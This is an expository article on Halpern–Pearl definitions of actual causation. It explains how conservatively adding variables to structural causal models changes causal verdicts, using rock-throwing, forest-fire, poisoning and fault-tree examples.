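# How adding variables to a causal model changes Halpern–Pearl verdicts about actual causes

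## Causal models and the three Halpern–Pearl definitions

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and the particular events that brought it about, as when a certain throw broke a certain window or thirty years of smoking gave one man lung cancer. It differs from general causation, as in "smoking causes cancer". Questions about actual causes mostly come up after the fact, often because somebody wants to know who is to blame or who has to pay. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a mathematical definition in *Causes and Explanations* (2001) and tightened it in the journal version (2005). Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). No definition of actual causation has won general acceptance, but according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) these three remain the most influential.

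Each of the three definitions gives verdicts only relative to a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations linking them. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it; Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. One model has a variable for each throw and one for the bottle. A larger model adds two variables, for whether each child's rock hits. The two models match on everything they both describe: who throws, whether the bottle shatters, and what would happen to the bottle if either child, or both, held back. But adding the variables changes the verdict on Billy's throw. In the smaller model it is a cause of the shattering (or part of a cause, by the 2015 definition), and in the larger one it is neither.

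### Causal models

A causal model M has exogenous variables, which represent background conditions and get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each of which gets its value from an equation. Formally, M is a pair (S, F). The signature S = (U, V, R) lists the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V, and the set R(Y) of possible values for each variable Y. F contains a function F_X for each endogenous variable X, which determines the value of X given the values of all the other variables. For example, if the equation for X is X = U + Y, then X = 5 when U = 2 and Y = 3, whatever the value of a further variable Z.

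The equals sign in a structural equation works like an assignment in a programming language. Rearranging X = U + Y into Y = X − U does not show that changing X would change Y. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock 2021) illustrates this asymmetry with a chain of four events: Suzy throws (ST = 1), her rock flies (SF = ST), it hits the window (SH = SF), and the window breaks (WB = SH). If something forces SH to 0, the window stays whole, but Suzy has still thrown and her rock has still flown, because changing a variable can affect only the variables downstream of it.

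Forcing a variable to a value in this way is an intervention. To set X to x, the modeller replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation alone, which gives a new model, M with X←x. A context u is a setting of the exogenous variables. Halpern and Pearl mostly restrict themselves to acyclic models, in which the endogenous variables can be ordered so that each depends only on the context and on earlier variables. An acyclic model has exactly one solution in each context, because one can work out the variables in that order.

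The notation for all this is compact. A primitive event is a statement of the form X = x about an endogenous variable, and φ stands for any combination of primitive events by "and", "or" and "not". Then

(M, u) ⊨ φ

means that φ is true in model M in context u, and

(M, u) ⊨ [X←x]φ

means that φ would be true in that context if an intervention set X to x. The letters X and x may also stand for several variables and a value for each.

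Halpern and Pearl define causes using equations that already encode causal relationships. This may look circular, but they answer that they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. The equations express general knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires, and the definition is for applying that knowledge to judge what caused a particular fire in June. It assumes that all the relevant facts are known. Rosenberg and Glymour, in their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, say that such theories are for circumstances in which almost everything except the causal verdict is known.

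The choice of variables already matters because the formalism allows only endogenous variables to be causes or effects. A forest fire needs oxygen, but oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in a model that leaves it out or treats it as exogenous. It can be a cause if the model makes it endogenous, as someone analysing fires on Mount Everest might do.

### The but-for test

The oldest test for a cause, and the usual one in law, asks whether the effect would have happened but for the candidate. In the notation, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) if both actually hold and there is some other value x′ with

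(M, u) ⊨ [X←x′]¬φ.

All three Halpern–Pearl definitions accept every but-for cause as a cause. However, the but-for test misses some causes. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same instant, and either would have been enough to shatter it, the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. The but-for test therefore counts neither throw as a cause. This is called overdetermination, where two or more events occur and each is sufficient for the effect.

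The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one sufficient event causes the effect and prevents a backup from causing it. Billy may be ready to throw but hold back when he sees Suzy throw, or his rock may already be in the air when the bottle breaks, as in the opening story. In both cases the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but nearly everyone still wants to call her throw the cause.

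David Lewis, the philosopher who did most to develop the counterfactual theory, tried to repair it in 1973 by saying that C causes E if a chain of events leads from C to E, each depending on the one before. Hitchcock shows that this repair works in some cases but not others. When Billy merely stands ready to throw, a model with variables for the two throws and the window contains no suitable chain, but adding a variable for the flight of Suzy's rock creates one. The flight depends on her throw, and the breaking depends on the flight, because if the rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy would already have decided not to throw. So adding a variable can change the verdict of Lewis's theory as well as those of Halpern and Pearl's definitions. Extra links don't help when both rocks hit simultaneously or when a backup rock is already in the air.

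Halpern and Pearl instead keep the but-for test but run it under a contingency, a setting of some of the other variables. If Billy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw, and that is enough to reveal her contribution. But if any contingency is allowed, irrelevant events can count as causes. Suppose a bystander sneezes while the rocks are flying. In the contingency where neither child throws, the bottle stays whole without the sneeze, so the sneeze passes the test. The bottle also stays whole with the sneeze, and a usable definition has to take that into account. The three definitions differ almost entirely in which contingencies they rule out.

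### Three versions of one condition

Under all three definitions, the candidate cause is a conjunction of one or more primitive events, X = x, and it is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold.

- AC1: both the candidate and the effect actually occur. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- AC2: the effect depends on the candidate under a permissible contingency. This is where the definitions part.
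- AC3: the candidate is minimal. No strict subset of the variables in X, with their actual values, satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this clause, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a fire.

**The original definition (2001).** Split the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X inside Z. Roughly, Z is the process that leads from the candidate to the effect, and W is whatever stands off to the side. Write z* for the actual values of the variables in Z. AC2 holds if there are values x′ and w such that

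(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w]¬φ, and

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W←w, Z′←z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z.

Part (a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w, where the values in w need not be the actual ones. Part (b) requires the effect to return when the candidate is reset to its actual value, even if any of the variables in the process are also reset to theirs. This rules out the sneeze as a cause, because with both throws set to 0 the bottle stays whole whether or not anyone sneezes.

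**The updated definition (2005).** Part (a) stays as it was. Part (b) becomes stricter:

(bᵘ) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W′←w, Z′←z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

In the original definition, the modeller sets the whole contingency together. The updated definition also requires the effect to survive when only part of the contingency is set and the remaining variables in W follow their own equations. Mark Hopkins and Pearl supplied the example that prompted the change. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun: D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact A loads, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Nobody would blame A's loading for the death. But in the contingency where B shoots and C does not, the prisoner dies if A loads and lives if A doesn't, so both (a) and (b) hold and the original definition counts A = 1 as a cause of death. Condition (bᵘ)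 also requires testing parts of that contingency. If C is set to 0 and B stays at its actual value of 0, the prisoner lives even though A loads, so A = 1 fails (bᵘ).

**The modified definition (2015).** The modeller may hold variables only at the values they actually have. There must be a set W of endogenous variables, none of them in X, with actual values w*, and some x′ such that

(M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w*]¬φ.

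No second part is necessary, because once the candidate is back at its actual value, every intervention sets a variable to the value it already had, so nothing changes and the effect holds by AC1. Halpern drew the idea from how people argue about the bottle. When asked why Suzy and not Billy broke it, they point to something that actually happened, namely that her rock hit it and his didn't.

A witness that X = x is a cause is a triple (W, w, x′), made up of the contingency and the candidate's alternative value. Each conjunct of a cause is called part of a cause. This second term is unnecessary under the original definition, because Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that original causes are always single events. Causes under the updated and modified definitions can have several conjuncts. Halpern and Pearl wrote in 2005 that updated causes were also always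 single events, but Halpern found in 2008 that they are not.

Halpern's 2015 paper named the three definitions original, updated and modified. Readers need to know which one a verdict relies on, and the labels in the literature can mislead them. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses "the HP definition" to mean the updated one. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use the modified one, which they call the simplest to state and the easiest to use. The modified definition is also easier to compute than the original. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, while under the original the problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problem that begins with NP.

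### The three-variable rock model

The smaller model of the bottle has endogenous variables ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The context settles who throws, and the one interesting equation is

BS = ST ∨ BT.

In the actual context, Suzy and Billy both throw, so ST = BT = BS = 1. Neither throw is a but-for cause of BS = 1, because the bottle still shatters under [ST←0], from Billy's throw, and under [BT←0], from Suzy's.

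Under the original definition, Suzy's throw (ST = 1) is a cause of BS = 1, with W = {BT}, the contingency BT = 0, and Z = {ST, BS}. Part (a) holds because [ST←0, BT←0] gives BS = 0. Part (b) holds because [ST←1, BT←0] gives BS = 1, and resetting BS to its actual value of 1 doesn't change that.

The updated definition also requires checking the empty subset of the contingency, the only one not yet tested. In that case Billy throws as he actually did and the bottle still shatters, so ST = 1 is a cause under this definition too. By symmetry, BT = 1 is a cause under both definitions. The conjunction ST = 1 ∧ BT = 1 is not a cause under either, because AC3 rules out a conjunction when one of its conjuncts is a cause by itself.

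The modified definition rules out the contingency BT = 0 because Billy did throw. The bottle shatters whatever Suzy does, whether BT is held at its actual value of 1 or nothing is held fixed. Suzy's throw is therefore not a cause, and by symmetry neither is Billy's. With nothing held fixed, [ST←0, BT←0] gives BS = 0, but setting only one of the two variables to 0 does not, so ST = 1 ∧ BT = 1 is a cause and each throw is part of it.

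Halpern sees merit in both answers when either rock alone would have broken the bottle. The older definitions call each throw a cause outright, which is natural, but they give the same verdict when the bottle is so thick that breaking it takes both rocks (BS = ST ∧ BT). In that case each throw is a but-for cause, and hence a cause under all three definitions. Only the modified definition gives different verdicts in the two cases.

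Fang (2018), in the seminar slides *The HP Definition of Actual Causality*, considers an election with eleven voters and two possible outcomes. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is a but-for cause of the victory. If the candidate wins 11–0, each of the eleven votes is still a cause under the original and updated definitions, but no single vote is a cause under the modified definition. Under that definition, any six votes together are a cause, because six is the smallest number of votes that would have had to change to alter the result, and each vote is part of many such causes.

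### How the verdicts nest

In the rock model, the parts of the cause under the modified definition were exactly the causes under the original and updated definitions. Halpern proved that one direction of this always holds: if X = x is part of a cause of φ in (M, u) under the modified definition, then it is a cause of φ in (M, u) under the other two.

The proof shows the role of minimality. Suppose that X₁ = x₁ ∧ … ∧ Xₙ = xₙ is a cause under the modified definition. Then setting these variables to some alternative values x₁′, …, xₙ′ undoes the effect while the variables in a set W are held at their actual values. If n = 1, the same witness works for all three definitions. If n > 1, to show that X₁ = x₁ is a cause on its own, we add X₂, …, Xₙ at their alternative values to the contingency, alongside W. Part (a) of the older definitions then holds because the intervention is the same.

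Part (bᵘ) requires the effect to occur when we return X₁ to its actual value, keep any subset of X₂, …, Xₙ at their alternative values, and set any other variables we like to their actual values. If the effect failed to occur, the variables still at alternative values would satisfy the modified AC2 without X₁, while the other variables we set are held at their actual values, so the conjunction we began with would not have been minimal. If no variable is still at an alternative value, the interventions change nothing and the effect occurs as it actually did. The original definition's part (b) is the special case in which all of X₂, …, Xₙ keep their alternative values. In the rock model, the same step turns the pair into a witness for Suzy by moving Billy's throw from the candidate cause to the contingency, where it is set to 0.

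Both Fang and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) state that any part of a cause under the updated definition is a cause under the original one. Together with the previous result, this makes the original definition the most permissive of the three. An event that is not a cause under it cannot be even part of a cause under the other two.

None of the links holds in reverse, and one of Fang's examples separates all three definitions. A votes for a candidate (A = 1). Two scanners read the vote, B = A and C = A. One collector registers agreement between the scanners, D = B ∧ C, and another registers a reading by B without a vote behind it, D′ = B ∧ ¬A. The candidate wins if A, D or D′ is 1. Under the modified definition, the vote is the only cause of the victory among the vote and the two readings, because with A held at 1 the candidate wins whatever the scanners read. Under the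 updated definition, the pair B = 1 ∧ C = 1 is also a cause, because in the contingency A = 0 the candidate wins with both readings at 1 and loses with both at 0. Neither reading is an updated cause alone, because once A is 0 the other scanner, left to its equation, also reads 0. Under the original definition, each reading is a cause by itself, because the modeller may hold the other scanner at 1 throughout.

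### What three variables cannot express

All three definitions must give the same verdict on Suzy and Billy in the smaller model, because the equation BS = ST ∨ BT is symmetric, both throws have the value 1, and the verdicts depend only on the model. The forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match were each sufficient has the same structure.

The three-variable model contains no error, even for the story in which Suzy's rock lands first. Hitchcock sets two basic standards for a causal model: the values it yields should match what happened, and the counterfactuals it entails should be true. The model meets both standards whether the rocks land together or Suzy's lands first. But it leaves out which of these happened, so it gives the same verdict in both cases, that Billy's throw was a cause. That verdict is right only if the rocks land together.

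Halpern and Pearl accepted from the start that two closely related models can disagree about whether C caused E. They write in the 2005 paper: "We view this as a feature of our model, not a bug." In their view, people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model better represents what they care about, as lawyers already do. That is a fair description of many disputes, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on the choice of variables. Halpern and Pearl concede that they have no general theory of how to make this choice and that it is ultimately subjective. Hitchcock turns this concession into a question that one can try to answer with proofs. He asks when a definition's verdicts stay the same as variables are added to or removed from the model, and whether it is a merit in a definition if they do.

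## Adding a variable while keeping everything else fixed

Whether verdicts survive added variables depends on what the modeller is allowed to add, because with no restriction it is easy to get any verdict. Halpern shows this with the five-variable rock model. Its equations are SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits if she throws), BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits an intact bottle if he throws and hers hasn't hit) and BS = SH ∨ BH. Billy's throw is not a cause of the shattering in this model. Now add a variable BH₁ = BT and let it shatter the bottle too:

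BS = SH ∨ BH ∨ BH₁.

(Halpern's paper prints BT in place of BH, which gives the same verdict.) It is as though Billy's throw also tripped a hammer beside the bottle. Under the original and updated definitions, his throw is now a cause. In the contingency ST = 0, the bottle stays whole if Billy doesn't throw and shatters if he does. It shatters even if BH is reset to its actual value of 0, because BH₁ is still 1.

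This seems like cheating, as Halpern says, because adding BH₁ changes how the old variables are related. If Billy throws but neither rock hits (BT = 1 and SH = BH = 0), the bottle stays whole in the five-variable model but shatters once BH₁ is added.

### Conservative extensions

Halpern compares a legitimate addition to looking at the same scene through a better magnifying glass. The glass may reveal variables that nobody had noticed, but any setting of the old variables should still lead to the same observations. His Definition 4.2 makes this exact. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if both have the same exogenous variables, M′ contains every endogenous variable of M, and the following holds for every context u, every old variable X and every setting w of all the other old variables W:

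(M, u) ⊨ [W←w](X = x) if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [W←w](X = x).

The new variables follow their own equations while the modeller sets the old ones. The condition covers every context, not only the actual one.

The step from three variables to five in the rock example meets this condition. The context still determines ST and BT, so only BS needs checking, under the four settings of the two throws. If neither child throws, SH and BH are both 0 and the bottle stays whole. If Suzy throws, SH = 1, and if only Billy throws, BH = 1, so the bottle shatters in the other three settings. All four results agree with the three-variable model's equation BS = ST ∨ BT.

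The model with BH₁ is not a conservative extension of the five-variable model, because the two give different results when BT = 1 and SH = BH = 0. But it is a conservative extension of the three-variable model, since the bottle still shatters exactly when at least one child throws. Whether an addition is conservative therefore depends on the starting model. Adding SH and BH to the three-variable model is conservative, and so is adding BH₁ along with them, but the two resulting models give different verdicts on whether Billy's throw is a cause.

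Definition 4.2 requires M and M′ to agree only under interventions that set every old variable but one. Tests for causation often set one or two variables and let the equations determine the rest. Halpern's Lemma 4.3 shows that the models agree under these interventions too. If M′ is a conservative extension of M, every causal formula that mentions only old variables has the same truth value in (M, u) and (M′, u), for every context u.

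The proof is by induction along the causal order. We number the old variables X₁, …, Xₙ so that in M each depends only on the context and on lower-numbered variables. Definition 4.2 ensures that M′ adds no dependence among the old variables once the remaining old ones are set. Let [W←w] be any intervention on old variables.

- X₁ depends on no other old variable. Setting all the others, to any values, therefore leaves X₁ as it was. Definition 4.2 covers that larger intervention, so X₁ has the same value in both models.
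- Suppose that X₁, …, Xⱼ₋₁ have the same values in both models under [W←w]. Set those of them that are still free to the values they already have, which changes nothing. Set the free variables with numbers above j to any values, which makes no difference to Xⱼ. Every old variable except Xⱼ now has a set value, so by Definition 4.2 Xⱼ also agrees.

Once the two models agree on every primitive event under every intervention, they agree on every combination of those events formed with "and", "or" and "not". For example, [ST←0] leaves Billy's throw free, and it takes the value 1 in both rock models. The outcome for the bottle is therefore the same as under [ST←0, BT←1], which Definition 4.2 covers directly.

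Applying the lemma twice shows that a conservative extension of a conservative extension of M is a conservative extension of M. So if no single conservative extension of M changes a verdict, no sequence of them does either.

### Why verdicts can still change

The statement "X = x is a cause of φ" means that, for some contingency, certain causal formulas are true and, under the older definitions, remain true for all subsets of certain variables. Because "some" and "all" range over the model's endogenous variables, the statement is not itself a causal formula, and adding such variables changes its meaning.

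Halpern points out that adding a variable commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it. For example, the five-variable rock model determines what would happen if Billy threw, Suzy didn't, and Billy's rock still didn't hit, a case the three-variable model can't represent. These interventions can affect the dependence test, the preservation test in part (b) of the older definitions, and minimality.

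Added variables give the dependence test new contingencies. In the forest fire model, either the lightning (L) or the match (MD) is enough to start the fire, so FF = L ∨ MD. Neither is a cause by itself under the modified definition, just as neither throw is in the three-variable rock model. Halpern's 2015 paper adds the variable B = ¬L ∧ MD, for a fire due to the match alone, and changes the equation to FF = L ∨ B. This is a conservative extension, because FF still equals L ∨ MD whenever B follows its equation. The actual value of B is 0, so the modified definition allows the modeller to hold it there. With B at 0 and no lightning, the forest does not burn, so the lightning is now a cause by itself. Halpern and Pass describe a similar effect in a more general setting, where the modeller chooses which formulas may serve as witnesses. Allowing more formulas can admit causes that the standard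 definition does not.

The preservation test works against the candidate, because each new variable is one more that may be reset to its actual value. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, give an example from a canal lock in Utrecht. (A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to trace a system's failure back to failures of its components.) Migrating fish gather at the lock, and the operator opens it after seeing them on an underwater camera or after members of the public, who watch online, ring a virtual doorbell. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act:

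LF = EF ∨ (PF ∧ OF).

Suppose the electricity fails and the public fails to ring, but the operator acts, so that EF = PF = 1 and OF = 0. Under the original definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock's failure, using the contingency where the electricity works and the operator fails. If we add a variable for the alert failing, AF = PF ∧ OF, and let LF = EF ∨ AF, all the relations among the old variables stay the same, but the public's failure is no longer a cause. If AF belongs to the process, part (b) requires the lock to fail even when AF is set back to its actual value of 0, but the lock then opens because the electricity works. If AF belongs to the contingency instead, its value is fixed, so the public's behaviour has no effect on the lock.

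Under the updated definition, the public's failure is not a cause even in the smaller model, because the lock opens if the electricity works and the operator acts as he actually did. But adding variables can remove causes under this definition too. Billy's throw is a cause in the three-variable model but not in the five-variable model, where resetting BH to 0 leaves the bottle whole.

Adding a variable can make a conjunction non-minimal by allowing part of it to pass the dependence test. In the three-variable forest fire model, L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 is a cause under the modified definition. Once B is added, L = 1 passes the test by itself, so the conjunction is no longer minimal.

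### Verdicts that cannot change

Some verdicts depend on particular formulas in the old variables, which Lemma 4.3 preserves. Below, M′ is any conservative extension of M, and the effect φ contains only old variables.

**But-for causes.** When φ has a but-for cause X = x in (M, u), three formulas are true there: φ, X = x and, for some x′, [X←x′]¬φ. These formulas mention only old variables, so by the lemma they are also true in (M′, u). X = x is therefore a but-for cause of φ in (M′, u), and so a cause under all three definitions.

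By the same argument, if no alternative value of X undoes the effect in M, none does in M′. Added variables can therefore neither create nor remove a but-for cause. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner remains a cause of the victory however many clerks, scanners and tallies a modeller conservatively adds between the ballot and the result.

**Single events with an actual-value witness.** Now suppose that the effect depends on X = x when some other variables W are held at their actual values w*:

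(M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w*]¬φ.

By the lemma, this formula also holds in M′. The formula W = w* holds there too, so the values in the witness are still the actual ones. We let the new variables follow their equations. The same witness therefore shows that X = x is a cause in M′ under the modified definition.

It also works for the older definitions if we put the new variables in Z with the rest of the process. The preservation test then sets variables only to their actual values, so the effect still occurs.

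The modified definition allows only witnesses that hold variables at their actual values, so a single event that is a cause under it remains one in every conservative extension of the model. In the five-variable rock model, Suzy's throw is a cause under the modified definition, with BH held at its actual value of 0. It therefore remains a cause under all three definitions in every conservative extension of that model. The original and updated definitions also count some events as causes when every witness includes a non-actual value, and adding variables can stop these events from being causes. Billy's throw in the three-variable model is one example, because the bottle depends on it only if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw.

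It follows that, as a model grows by conservative extensions, the verdict on a single event under the modified definition can change at most once, from non-cause to cause. Halpern proved that under the updated definition the verdict can alternate forever, though suitable assumptions about normality prevent this.

Under the modified definition, if a single event is not a cause in the detailed model M′, it is not a cause in the simpler model M either, because a single event that is a cause in M remains one when the modeller adds the variables.

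### Conjunctions and their parts

This argument only partly applies to conjunctions. If changing X₁, …, Xₙ together undoes the effect in M while other variables are held at their actual values, it also does so in M′, so the conjunction still passes the modified dependence test. But the conjunction may no longer be minimal, because Lemma 4.3 covers only contingencies made of old variables, and a smaller conjunction may pass the test in M′ with a contingency that includes a new variable.

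An event can stop being part of a cause for the same reason. In the forest fire, the match was part of a cause under the modified definition only because it belonged to the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1. Adding B makes the lightning a cause by itself, and Halpern finds that the match is then no longer part of any cause.

Halpern also considers adding three variables to the same fire model instead, A = L ∧ ¬MD, B = ¬L ∧ MD and C = L ∧ MD, with FF = A ∨ B ∨ C. The lightning is a modified cause with B held at 0, and the match is a modified cause with A held at 0. The conjunction stops being a cause in this model too, but each conjunct is now a cause by itself. Halpern considers this difference between the two extended models a feature, because a modeller who includes A, B and C cares whether the fire came from the match, the lightning or both, while one who includes only B cares only whether it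 was due to the lightning. That is reasonable if the modeller has a reason to ask one question and not the other, but the equation FF = L ∨ MD does not provide such a reason.

However, adding variables cannot stop every event in the group from being part of a cause. The whole conjunction still passes the dependence test in M′, so we can drop conjuncts one at a time until no smaller set passes. The remaining conjunction is a cause under the modified definition, and it contains at least one of the original events.

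A conjunction that loses its status in this way never regains it. The smaller set that passes in M′ still passes in every further extension, so the larger one is never minimal again. The modified definition's verdict on a given conjunction can therefore change at most twice, from non-cause to cause and back. This argument does not limit how often the verdict on whether an event is "part of a cause" can change, because the event may become part of new conjunctions that include new variables.

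Conjunctions are also safe in the special case of fault trees. Caltais and colleagues prove that whether a set of component failures is a modified cause of the system's failure depends only on which combinations of component failures bring the system down, not on the intermediate gates. Fault trees use "and" and "or" but never "not", so repairing a component can prevent other failures but never cause one. Holding an intermediate variable at 0 then changes nothing, because it would have stayed at 0 anyway, and holding one at 1 can only keep the system in its failed state. The test therefore reduces to whether repairing all the candidate components at once prevents the system's failure, which can be written as a formula in the old variables. The forest fire behaves differently because the equation for B contains ¬L. Even without negation, the original and updated definitions can give different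 verdicts for equivalent trees, as the original definition does in the lock example.

### Which verdicts are stable

Adding a variable can turn a negative verdict into any positive verdict that can arise, except one of but-for causation. Suppose a machine runs (E = 1) whether or not a key is in place (K = 1). Add a sensor N = K, and let the machine stop only if the key is out while the sensor reads 1. This mismatch never arises unless someone interferes with the sensor, so the extension is conservative. But if the key is in place, the sensor's actual value is 1, and [K←0, N←1] stops the machine. The key being in place is therefore now a cause of the machine running under all three definitions.

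With two keys, let N = K₁ ∨ K₂, and let the machine stop only if both keys are out while the sensor reads 1. If both keys are actually in place, the conjunction K₁ = 1 ∧ K₂ = 1 becomes a cause under the modified definition, and neither key is a cause alone. Under the original and updated definitions, each key becomes a cause by itself, but showing this requires a contingency in which the other key is out.

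Adding variables can also change whether a conjunction is a cause under the updated definition. In a version of the vote-scanner example, Halpern shows that B = 1 ∧ C = 1 becomes a cause when D′ = B ∧ ¬A is added to the model, and stops being one when D″ = D ∧ ¬A is also added. The original definition never counts a conjunction of two or more events as a cause, so the table omits that case.

| Verdict in the smaller or larger model | Definition | Can a conservative extension remove it? | Can a conservative extension create it? |
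|---|---|---|---|
| A single event is a but-for cause | All three | No | No |
| A single event is a cause | Modified | No | Yes |
| A single event is a cause, with a witness at actual values | Original, updated | No | Yes |
| A single event is a cause, but every witness includes a non-actual value | Original, updated | Yes | Yes |
| A conjunction of two or more events is a cause | Modified | Yes, and it cannot return | Yes |
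| A conjunction of two or more events is a cause | Updated | Yes | Yes |
| An event is part of a cause | Updated, modified | Yes, unless the event is itself a cause with a witness at actual values | Yes |

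## How an added variable removes a cause

If a candidate counts as a cause under the original or updated definition only because of contingencies that never arose, a conservative extension of the model can stop it from counting as one. In the best-known examples, adding a few well-chosen variables is enough. These variables usually represent whether the process that would have led from the candidate to the effect actually took place.

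### Billy's rock never hits

In the three-variable model, Billy's throw is a cause because the bottle depends on it in the contingency ST = 0. The larger model has the equations

SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, BS = SH ∨ BH.

When both children throw, SH = 1 and BH = 0. The old contingency still satisfies part (a), because neither rock hits when ST = BT = 0. But it fails part (b), because if we return BT to 1, keep ST at 0 and reset BH to its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole.

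This reset has to leave out SH, because if we also put SH back to its actual value of 1, the bottle would shatter and the test would not detect the problem. Halpern uses the example to explain why part (b) covers every subset of the process variables, not just the whole set.

The larger model also offers contingencies that the smaller one lacked, and Billy's throw is a non-cause only if they all fail. One argument covers them all, and it will cover several later examples too. Suppose that the effect is Y = 1, with the equation

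Y = V ∨ R.

Suppose also that V is actually 0, and that R depends on neither V nor the candidate X, so that X can affect Y only through V. Part (a) requires a contingency in which Y = 0 when X has its alternative value, so V and R must both be 0 there. Now return X to its actual value. R is still 0, because it doesn't depend on X. If V belongs to the contingency, it is still 0 as well. If V belongs to the process, part (b) lets us reset it to its actual value, which is also 0. Either way Y = 0, and part (b) fails. (Y itself can't belong to the contingency, because parts (a) and (b) would then require it to have two different values under the same setting.)

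In the rock model, V is BH and R is SH, so Billy's throw is not a cause under the original definition. That definition is the most permissive of the three, so his throw is not even part of a cause under the other two.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, draw a rule from this example. To argue in a case of preemption that one event was the cause and another wasn't, the modeller needs a variable whose value depends on which one was the cause. They compare this with how a lawyer might show in court that A's shot, not B's, killed the victim, by presenting evidence that the bullet entered from the left, where A was standing.

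The new variables must also allow separate interventions. A single variable H, equal to 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does, can't replace SH and BH. It can't represent the case where neither rock hits, and Halpern and Hitchcock note that no contingency in that model makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw. Other variables also work, however. Halpern and Pearl gave a model with a separate variable for whether the bottle has shattered at each moment, and it yields the same verdicts on both children.

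### A loaded gun and an unused antidote

In Hopkins and Pearl's loaded-gun example, D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. A loads a gun that B never fires, and the prisoner dies because C shoots. The original definition nevertheless counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death. Halpern (2008) recalls in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that the updated definition fixed this by further constraining contingencies. Adding a variable to the model also fixes it, without changing the original definition.

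The unwanted witness for A = 1 uses the contingency B = 1, C = 0. Add a variable for death by B's gun:

E = A ∧ B, D = E ∨ C.

E's actual value is 0 because B didn't shoot. The contingency still passes part (a), because E and C are both 0 if A doesn't load. But it fails part (b), which lets us reset E to 0 when A loads, and the prisoner then lives. Every other contingency fails too, by the argument above, with E as V and C as R. The Utrecht lock has the same structure, with the public's failure to ring in place of A's loading.

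Both solutions use the fact that B didn't shoot. The updated definition tests what happens when C is set to 0 and B keeps its actual value. The new variable puts the same fact into the process, where the original part (b) can use it.

The antidote example is harder for the older definitions, because the updated one gets it wrong as well. An assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard, knowing nothing of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people would not call the antidote a cause of the survival. Let A = 1 mean that the assassin does *not* add poison, B = 1 that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS = 1 that the victim survives. Then

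VS = A ∨ B,

which is the three-variable rock model with new labels. Under the original and updated definitions, B = 1 is a cause, because in the contingency A = 0 the victim survives only with the antidote. Under the modified definition it is part of a cause, A = 1 ∧ B = 1.

Now add a variable PN for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison:

PN = ¬A ∧ B, VS = A ∨ PN.

There was no poison, so PN is actually 0. In the contingency where the assassin adds poison, part (b) lets us reset PN to 0, and the victim dies despite the antidote. The general argument applies again, with PN as V and A as R, so the bodyguard's action is no longer even part of a cause under any of the definitions. (Another treatment keeps the three variables and excludes the contingency because poisoning coffee is abnormal.)

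The assassin's restraint remains a cause under the older definitions. Under the modified definition, it goes from being part of a cause to being a cause by itself, because the victim dies if the assassin adds poison while PN is held at 0. The same happens to Suzy's throw in the rock model. For anyone who thinks that nothing caused the victim to survive, because nothing ever threatened him, adding PN solves only part of the problem, since the assassin's restraint still counts as a cause.

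Halpern and Hitchcock's intuition is that new variables don't affect the verdicts unless they change the "topology" of the model by creating another path of influence to the effect. A variable for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire creates no new path. But SH and BH create one from Suzy's throw through SH to BH and on to the bottle, and PN creates one from the assassin's choice through PN to the victim. This test fails for the original definition in the loaded gun example, where A, B and C each have one path to the prisoner's death before and after E is added, yet the verdict on A changes. Halpern and Hitchcock were using the updated definition, under which A was not a cause even before E was added.

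### One equation, two stories

BH, E and PN each stand for something that could happen: a rock hitting a bottle, a shot from a particular gun, a chemical reaction. In other examples it is less clear what the added variables stand for. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn suggested one in which a switch S selects between two ways of turning on a bulb C:

C = (¬S ∧ A) ∨ (S ∧ B).

A switch S connects a bulb to battery A when S = 0 and to battery B when S = 1. Both batteries are in place (A = B = 1) and S = 1, so the bulb is on. B = 1 is a but-for cause of the bulb being on. S = 1 is a cause under the original and updated definitions, with the contingency A = 0. A = 1 is also a cause under both, with the contingency S = 0, even though battery A is disconnected.

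Halpern says the modified definition handles this example without extra variables. Under that definition, A = 1 is not a cause by itself, but it is part of the cause S = 1 ∧ A = 1, because the bulb goes out if we move the switch to 0 and remove battery A, and neither change is enough alone.

Adding a variable for each route removes A under all three definitions:

D = ¬S ∧ A, E = S ∧ B, C = D ∨ E.

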